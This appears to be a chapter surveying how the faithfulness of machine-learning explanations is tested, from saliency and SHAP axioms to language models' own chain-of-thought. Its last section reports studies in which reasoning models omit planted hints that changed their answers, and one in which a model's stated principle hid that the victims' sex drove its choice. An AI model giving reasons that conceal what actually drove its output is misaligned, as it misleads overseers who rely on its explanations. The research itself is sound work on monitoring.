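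Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scoring gives an excellent score to a method that produces pure noise, because two heatmaps of noise have almost nothing in common. They also showed that a faithful heatmap should often stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful heatmap will leave it blank both before and after randomization.

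Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation results with those of a deletion test, which blurs parts of the picture. Guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in the deletion test. How much a heatmap changes is therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how researchers randomise the network. A heatmap that does not change at all is still a useful warning sign, although Yona and Greenfeld's example shows that the pictures may be why it stays the same.

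### Building a case with a known answer

These tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew the right explanation in advance, which they can sometimes arrange by designing data that a model can classify in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to name the digit, and each reached 99 per cent accuracy. For the same picture, a correct heatmap should highlight the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Heatmaps from both gradients and guided backpropagation did this.

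High accuracy justifies treating the answer as known, because a network that ignored the shape could not identify it so reliably. The justification is weaker for the paired photographs, where the network reached only about 77 per cent accuracy. A person's outline of the relevant object is a known answer only if the task forces the model to use that object. Otherwise, comparing an explanation with the outline tests plausibility. Researchers can also plant a bias in a model and check whether explanations reveal it.

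The main difficulty is that artificial cases tend to be simple. Tomsett and colleagues generated images by rules so that they would know the correct heatmaps, but they could do this only with very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex models and data. A method may therefore pass an easy test and still fail on a harder case, though failing the easy test is a reason to doubt it.

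### Do the tests agree?

Complete knowledge of the model does not always determine one correct attribution. The table shows three explanations of the applicant's score of 0.9 and how much each one misjudges the drop in score from deleting one or both features. The SHAP values use an applicant with neither feature as the reference input. The "one at a time" explanation reports the drop from deleting each feature separately.

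| Explanation | Income | No arrears | Error for income (true loss 0.6) | Error for no arrears (true loss 0.4) | Error for both (true loss 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| One at a time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

All three explanations rank income first, so a deletion test that checks only the order gives them the same score. Their average error is also the same, 0.10. If the tester squares the errors before averaging, LIME scores best, with 0.010, compared with 0.015 for SHAP and 0.030 for the separate deletions. If the test only deletes both features together, SHAP has no error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a faithfulness measure of this kind and notes that methods whose contributions must add up to the total pass it automatically. No two contributions can match all three losses,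 because 0.6 and 0.4 do not add up to 0.7.

Tomsett and colleagues found that tests of faithfulness can disagree. They tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small pictures, using one network. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, either SHAP or gradients multiplied by the input did best, depending on the replacement colours. They then removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the output nearly unchanged if the ranking is good. The edge detector was among the best on this test, although it has no access to the network. It gives low ranks to flat areas of colour, and replacing these with the average colour destroys little information. The deletion score also had little relation to a measure that changes one pixel at a time, with correlations between 0 and 0.34. They stress that results from one network cannot show how common such disagreements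 are.

More recent results support this. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes/no faithfulness metrics to explanations written by language models. On the ECQA question set, the metrics disagreed in 48 per cent of cases on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

Shanklin and colleagues (2026) give the most developed account of why this happens. They prove that three well-known criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the criteria test different claims. Some test whether the numbers in an attribution predict changes in the output. Others test whether the output depends on the named features, as comprehensiveness does, or whether those features are enough to keep the output, as sufficiency does. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or large savings, and an applicant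 has both. The explanation "because you have a guarantor" fails on comprehensiveness, since she would be approved without one, but passes on sufficiency, since the guarantor alone is enough.

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, better measurement will not remove the disagreement, and testers have to choose the criterion that fits the explanation's purpose. Their main example is credit refusals, where American lenders must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved profile.

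Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the passing score, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. They also describe a case in which the method leaves out the most useful reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method divides the 4 points equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

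Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models because a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes nearly the same position. It accepts black boxes for such decisions only when they are absolutely necessary, and says they probably never are.

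The tests give her argument some support. A person facing a decision needs to know whether the explanation of that decision is faithful, and a good average score for the method does not show that. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently their tests ranked the explanation methods from one picture to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance, the best result was 0.48, well below 0.65, the level under which they consider such agreement unreliable. A method that does best on average could therefore easily do badly on the next picture.

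Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation that simplifies a model loses information and must deviate from the model for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that researchers need standards for judging when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, whether for a particular task, a group of similar inputs or a single case. They add that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing too. Some researchers treated attention weights, the numbers by which certain language models weigh different words, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that. This is a fair warning about complex networks that their designers call interpretable, but it applies less to a list of three rules, which anyone can follow from input to output.

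Rudin's argument is also weaker against a counterfactual, because leaving out most of the model doesn't make a counterfactual wrong. If the applicant the lender refused asks whether his arrears decided the outcome, one correct counterfactual answers his question, and running the model once is enough to check it.

Such a partial account is safe only if people do not apply it to other questions. An officer might wrongly conclude, for example, that arrears lower everyone's score by the same amount. Rudin's case is strongest for questions about the whole model, such as a regulator's. It is also strongest when a readable model predicts as well as the black box, because the lender then does not need to test post-hoc explanations.

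## Axioms, stability and agreement between methods

Tests of faithfulness can contradict one another, so some researchers try to assess explanations by proof instead. They state conditions, called axioms, that any good feature attribution should meet, and work out which methods meet them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) chose this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of an experiment that would show whether a strange attribution was due to the method, the model or the unnatural inputs that the experiment created.

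### The Shapley axioms

The best-known axioms come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the standard axioms, which amount to the following:

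- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles in the model, and with equal values in both the input and the reference, receive equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that the model does not use receives zero.
- Additivity, also called linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two.

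Many papers call efficiency "completeness", but it has nothing to do with how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives feature i the contribution φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

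The loan model's two features, income and a clean record (no arrears), can be added in two orders. If the reference is an applicant with neither feature, adding income first raises the score by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, and adding the clean record then raises it by 0.4, to 0.9. In the other order, the clean record adds 0.1 and income adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives income (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 and the clean record (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, which add up to the total increase of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

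The model's formula, f = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.1·A + 0.3·I·A, shows why the axioms allow no other answer. Additivity means each term can be divided separately. The term 0.3·I depends only on income, so income receives all of the 0.3. Having no arrears likewise receives the 0.1 from 0.1·A. The two features are interchangeable in the last term, 0.3·I·A, so each receives 0.15.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three conditions for SHAP made symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a rule that always adds the features in the same order and still satisfies all three conditions. With income first, it gives the applicant 0.3 for income and 0.4 for no arrears. The uniqueness result therefore needs symmetry as well. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry to use knowledge about which features cause which.

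### The same axioms, different questions

The axioms do not determine the reference input. The table gives Shapley values for the same applicant and model with different references.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | No arrears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Steady income, in arrears | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No steady income, no arrears | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
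| Average over all four types | 0.475 | 0.2625 | 0.1625 | 0.425 |

Every row satisfies the axioms. In the second row, income has an attribution of zero because the applicant and the reference both have an income, so the clean record accounts for the whole difference. An officer who saw only this row might conclude that the model ignores income, although losing it would lower the applicant's score by 0.6 points.

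Sundararajan and Najmi say that the many versions of the Shapley value make the uniqueness result "meaningless". This seems too harsh once someone has chosen a reference, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for that case, with two further axioms. They also suggest choosing the reference to suit the reader. For a refused applicant, the reference could have the applicant's age, so that the explanation attributes nothing to age, which he cannot change.

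A method also cannot avoid choosing a baseline by dividing up the output itself instead of its difference from the baseline's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that gives everyone the same nonzero score. No feature affects the score, so every contribution must be zero, but the contributions must also add up to the score.

### Integrated gradients

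Integrated gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed it to satisfy two further axioms. The first, sensitivity, requires a feature to receive a non-zero contribution if it is the only difference between the input and the reference and their outputs differ. Plain gradients violate this axiom. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

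The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks to receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input. The lender's formula and its table of scores are such a pair. The axiom therefore implies that an explanation should match a model's outputs rather than its internal computation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, violate the axiom.

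For feature i, integrated gradients compute (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where F is the network, x the input and x′ the reference. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. In the loan example, this requires outputs for feature values between 0 and 1, which no applicant has. Applying the four-term formula to these values gives contributions of 0.45 for income and 0.25 for no arrears, the same as the Shapley values. But changing the last term to 0.3·I²·A would change the contributions to 0.50 and 0.20, even though all four types of applicant would keep their scores. The explanation of a real applicant's score can therefore depend on the model's outputs for inputs that no applicant can have.

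Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently for the same output. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it alone limits the output, while the Shapley rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They prove that the straight line from the reference to the input, which integrated gradients use, is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike. However, averaging over many paths, as the Shapley rule does, satisfies the same axioms.

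### Keeping or breaking correlations

A method that uses an average instead of one reference input needs a rule for filling in the missing features. It can draw their values from all applicants, which breaks the correlations between features, or only from applicants who have the same known feature values, which keeps the correlations.

Suppose another lender's model gives 0.9 to applicants with a steady income and 0.5 to everyone else. Half of the applicants have a steady income, so the average score is 0.7. The same half have savings, which the model ignores. For an applicant with both, a method that treats income and savings as independent attributes 0.2 to income and nothing to savings. A method that accounts for their correlation attributes 0.1 to each, because knowing that she has savings is enough to predict her score of 0.9.

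The second answer violates the dummy axiom if one applies the axiom to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicted diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of them, but the version that keeps correlations gave all seven non-zero contributions. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. But breaking the correlation means running the model on people with savings and no steady income. No such people appear in the data, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Keeping the correlation can also help someone looking for proxies.

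Even a method that credits only the features a model uses can mislead a reader who wants to learn about the world. Suppose recorded incomes are higher in expensive towns, and a model that predicts loan repayment subtracts local prices from income to estimate what people can afford. Local prices may have no association with repayment, but the model still needs them for this estimate. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and reports that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give them importance. This is a fault if a loan officer wants to know which features are associated with repayment, but not if she wants to know which ones the model uses.

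### The impossibility theorems

The officer may also want to use an attribution to infer what the model would do if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether she can. Its results apply to methods that satisfy efficiency and additivity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They also assume a moderately rich range of possible models, which roughly means that knowing how a model behaves near one input leaves open how it behaves elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

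The user has to decide from an attribution which of two claims about the model is true, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no rule for reading the attribution does better than random guessing. In that case, the share of true claims the rule accepts plus the share of false claims it rejects is at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

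Suppose that two lenders' models use income as their only feature, and that both have an average score of 0.5 and give a score of 0.9 at an income of £40,000. Efficiency requires the attribution to income to be +0.4 in both cases. But just above £40,000 the first model's score rises and the second's falls, perhaps because the second lender had few wealthy customers and its model fitted them badly. If the officer reads "+0.4" as "more income would help", she is right only about the first model, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model she has.

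With two features, a feature that matters can even have a contribution of zero. Suppose the loan table were 0.6 for applicants with neither feature, 0.3 for income alone, 0.5 for a clean record alone and 0.6 for both. For an applicant with both features, the Shapley value of income, measured against the average applicant, is zero, although losing it would lower her score to 0.5. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses specially constructed models to argue that SHAP scores can mislead. It adds that the SHAP software makes the problem worse because it only approximates the scores.

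The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about ordinary models. It does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to plain gradients when the question is about very small changes, since gradients measure exactly that and do not satisfy efficiency. The simplest alternative to attribution is to run the model again with the change in question. The loan officer would enter a higher income and read the new score, which is a counterfactual test.

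*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complicated models and suggesting no clear way forward. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving contributions to groups as well as to single features. In the original loan model, such an explanation could give 0.3 to income, 0.1 to no arrears and 0.3 to the two together. This correctly predicts the loss from removing income (0.6), no arrears (0.4) or both (0.7). Separate contributions for the two features could not predict all three losses. However, the number of possible groups doubles with every added feature.

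*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader impossibility result. Before seeing an explanation, a person knows the model's output for one input, so the model could be any of those they consider possible that give this output. The explanation rules some of these out. It counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general, but they are if the functions cannot change too abruptly.

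Günther and colleagues want developers to disclose how simple or robust the model is, or to guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. They find it hard to imagine that current explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. Their standard suits an auditor who wants to learn about the model, but it is stricter than a rejected applicant needs if he only asks about his own case.

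### Stability

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs and across repeated runs. One way to make an explanation stable is to guarantee that it holds for a region of inputs. A common measure of stability across similar inputs is the local Lipschitz ratio, L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, where φ(x) is the explanation for x and x′ ranges over the inputs within a small distance of x. This is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, so a lower value means a more stable explanation.

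A model's score might rise evenly from 0.5 at an income of £20,000 to 0.9 at £40,000. With £20,000 as the reference, income contributes 0.198 to the score at £29,900 and 0.202 at £30,100. The explanation changes by 0.004 over £200, a ratio of 0.02 per £1,000. A second model gives a score of 0.5 below £30,000 and 0.9 from there on. Income's contribution then jumps from 0 to 0.4 over the same £200, a ratio of 2 per £1,000, which is a hundred times higher.

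Both explanations are correct. The second is unstable because the model is, and smoothing it would hide the threshold from an applicant who missed it by £100. A method that reported "+0.3 for income" to everyone would have a perfect ratio of zero but be wrong about nearly everyone. It therefore makes sense to require stability only where the model responds smoothly, the condition Nauta and colleagues attach to continuity.

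Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that stability can also conflict with usefulness. They show that, in general, no single attribution method can always point towards a change that would help the person and also be robust to small changes in the input. For example, a lender might approve loans below £10,000 or above £20,000, the larger ones because they are secured on a house. An applicant who requests slightly less than £15,000 should be told to ask for less, and one who requests slightly more than £15,000 should be told to ask for more. The attribution therefore has to switch from negative to positive around £15,000. If it changes gradually, it passes through zero, where it gives no advice. One way around this is to offer several attributions, as Wachter and colleagues do with counterfactuals.

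Some instability does come from the method. In the diabetes study, Sundararajan and Najmi report that after they added a tiny amount of noise, the version of SHAP that keeps correlations gave all ten features identical contributions. The noise makes every value unique, so once the method fixes any one feature, the only patient left to average over is the one it is explaining. The feature fixed first in a given ordering therefore receives the entire attribution. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this problem, but different definitions of "similar" produced different attributions.

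Attributions can also vary between training runs. *Signal or noise* describes networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using the same data but different random starting points. All of them performed well, yet the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, it was 0.57. The paper cites implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. These networks may have learned different patterns, in which case faithful attributions should differ.

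Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models that made identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but not between models of different types, such as trees and linear models. If steady income and savings always occur together, one model can use income and another savings and still make the same prediction for every real applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation a method can be both faithful and stable only if it sometimes declines to rank the two features, because a faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A faithful explanation of the lender's model therefore need not show what generally matters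 for repayment.

### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

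Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top features:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only those in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those with the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

Suppose one method ranks income (+), arrears (−), age (+) and savings (+) as the top features, in that order, and another ranks income (+), arrears (+), savings (+) and postcode (−). Their feature agreement is 0.75, their rank and sign agreement are both 0.5, and their signed rank agreement is 0.25. The remaining two measures compare the order of any features the user selects. One correlates the two rankings, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

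The researchers applied the measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in several cases, meaning that their rankings tended to run in opposite directions. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top eleven words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Random sampling is unlikely to have caused the disagreements, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

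A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the output responds to a feature, and the second also accounts for the feature's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about gradients and SHAP, and recommends several checks to confirm that a disagreement is real before anyone reports it. The methods should explain the same output with the same features, treat missing features alike and use the same reference. The analyst should also measure how far each method's approximation is from a more exact calculation.

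Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, participants picked SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was on offer, and gradients multiplied by the input only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third appealed to intuition about the features, which judges whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

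Later work has traced more of the causes of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out that a single method can give different explanations when the reference or another setting changes, as it did for the loan applicant. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features, such as the bonus in the loan model, and to the choice between keeping and breaking correlations. That choice is enough to cause disagreement by itself, even for a feature that enters the model as a simple linear term. The paper's method looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree, so that an analyst knows where the choice of method matters less.

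*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between methods part of the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This may produce a model that is easier to explain, but agreement does not prove that an explanation is right. Several heatmap methods could agree merely because they all trace the outlines in a photograph. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so auditors still have to test the explanations against the model even when two methods agree.

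## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a large language model, a network trained to produce text. The officer pastes in an application and reads "Approve", followed by "The applicant has a steady income and no arrears." If she asks whether the postcode mattered, she gets a fluent answer to that too.

The model generates its explanation the same way as its verdict, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for a loan looks like, so it can generate one whether or not that reason affected the verdict. No step in the process inspects the computation behind the verdict. LIME can also be wrong, but its numbers are at least based on running the model on altered inputs.

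An explanation can also come before the answer. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which can influence the answer because the model processes them before giving it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning has a second advantage. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on an ordinary reply.

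Grading an explanation's text cannot show whether the explanation is faithful. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) applied a rubric modelled on essay marking to explanations by people and six language models. The rubric covers qualities such as grammar, conciseness and plausibility, but leaves out fidelity and transparency because these concern a model's inner workings. The models lost marks mainly for wordiness. The officer's one-line explanation might score well on such a rubric even if the verdict had depended on the postcode.

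### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues such as an expert's supposed answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

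Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had picked this option in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to the option it suggested. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

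Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4 per cent of the time, a hint from the professor 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent.

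These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, which raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. The rate for the professor hint was 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9, because the search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge assessed whether the answer depended on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The two studies therefore do not show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

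In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. Young concludes that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation may be that short replies leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the hint had an effect, since a model that wavers between options may have switched anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises this problem for all tests of this type. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for it by first running the model many times with and without the hint. Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 80 per cent of runs with the hint and 40 per cent without. Of the answers that matched the hint when it was given, at least half must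 be due to it. If a reader of the reasoning attributes 40 per cent of all these matching answers to the hint, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.5 avoids penalising the model for not mentioning the hint when it made no difference.

With that correction, an unmentioned hint is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete. A mentioned hint shows only that the explanation included one conspicuous cause, and we learn little from it about what causes ordinary answers. The test also works less well on better models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong models fall for planted hints less and less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

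### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Other tests change a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four such changes on a 175-billion-parameter model, each meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

In their first test, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it to answer immediately. If the answer already matched the one it gave after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences had not determined it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

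The researchers then inserted a mistake into the text and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct answer, so it was clearly using the text.

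The other two changes tested whether the text helps for some reason other than its content. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave no higher accuracy than answering directly, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the text made little difference, which suggests that the wording did not carry a hidden code. These results come from a 2023 model that typically wrote about four sentences, and they may not hold for current models, which write far more.

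Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more questions without it. Having a model split a question into simpler parts can increase this dependence. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that errors in the reasoning changed a model's answer much more often when it worked this way.

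If a model gives the same answer after its explanation is deleted, the explanation may still be correct. The lender's model might choose "Approve" because of the income and the clean record as soon as it has processed the application, and then write a sentence that correctly gives both reasons. Deleting that sentence would not change the answer. A change in the answer also does not show that the original reasoning was faithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares removing the reasoning with replacing it by incorrect reasoning. Removal changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the models hardly needed reasoning, yet incorrect reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model.

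The results of removing single sentences are harder to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 leading models this way and classes the reasoning of most general-purpose ones as "decorative", because removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. But reasoning often repeats itself, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) notes that a model can recover the right answer from the other steps even after an important one is removed. Tests that delete features had the same difficulty with the loan applicant's savings and income.

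Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided this problem by cutting off everything after a given sentence. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science questions, keeping only cases where the reasoning clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. This point often came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. The text that followed often included doubts or proposals to check the work again, but it had almost no effect on the answer.

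As a further check, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs when the altered numbers came after the jump, and in 61 per cent when they came before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the second case the researchers also removed the later text, in which the model might have recovered. The earlier part of the reasoning contained real work, including tentative answers that the model later dropped, but the final "let me double-check" was not evidence of care.

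### Predicting the model's other answers

A test of counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a related input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, predicts the new answer, and then predicts again after seeing the explanation. Both predictions are needed because many answers are easy to guess without any explanation.

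Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as one of a patient who may have heart disease, and asked each model for a yes/no decision and an explanation. The changed questions used other records that differed from the original in at most two features. The predictors were five language models, so the results concern what a language model, rather than a person, can learn from an explanation.

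The measure is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain: (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without). If a predictor gets 70 of 100 new answers right without the explanation and 79 with it, the score is 9/30, or 30 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. Averages by dataset ranged from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

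In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the stated principle would have missed that the sex of the victims changed the decision.

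An explanation can be useful without drawing on any knowledge the model has of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had more predictive value in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on scores of 30 to 36 per cent. Mayne and colleagues see this gap as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Its small size also means that an outside model could supply most of the predictive value by working from the question and the answer.

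Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, then trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The task was different and the models were weaker, so this result does not refute Mayne and colleagues, but any contribution from self-knowledge appears to be small.

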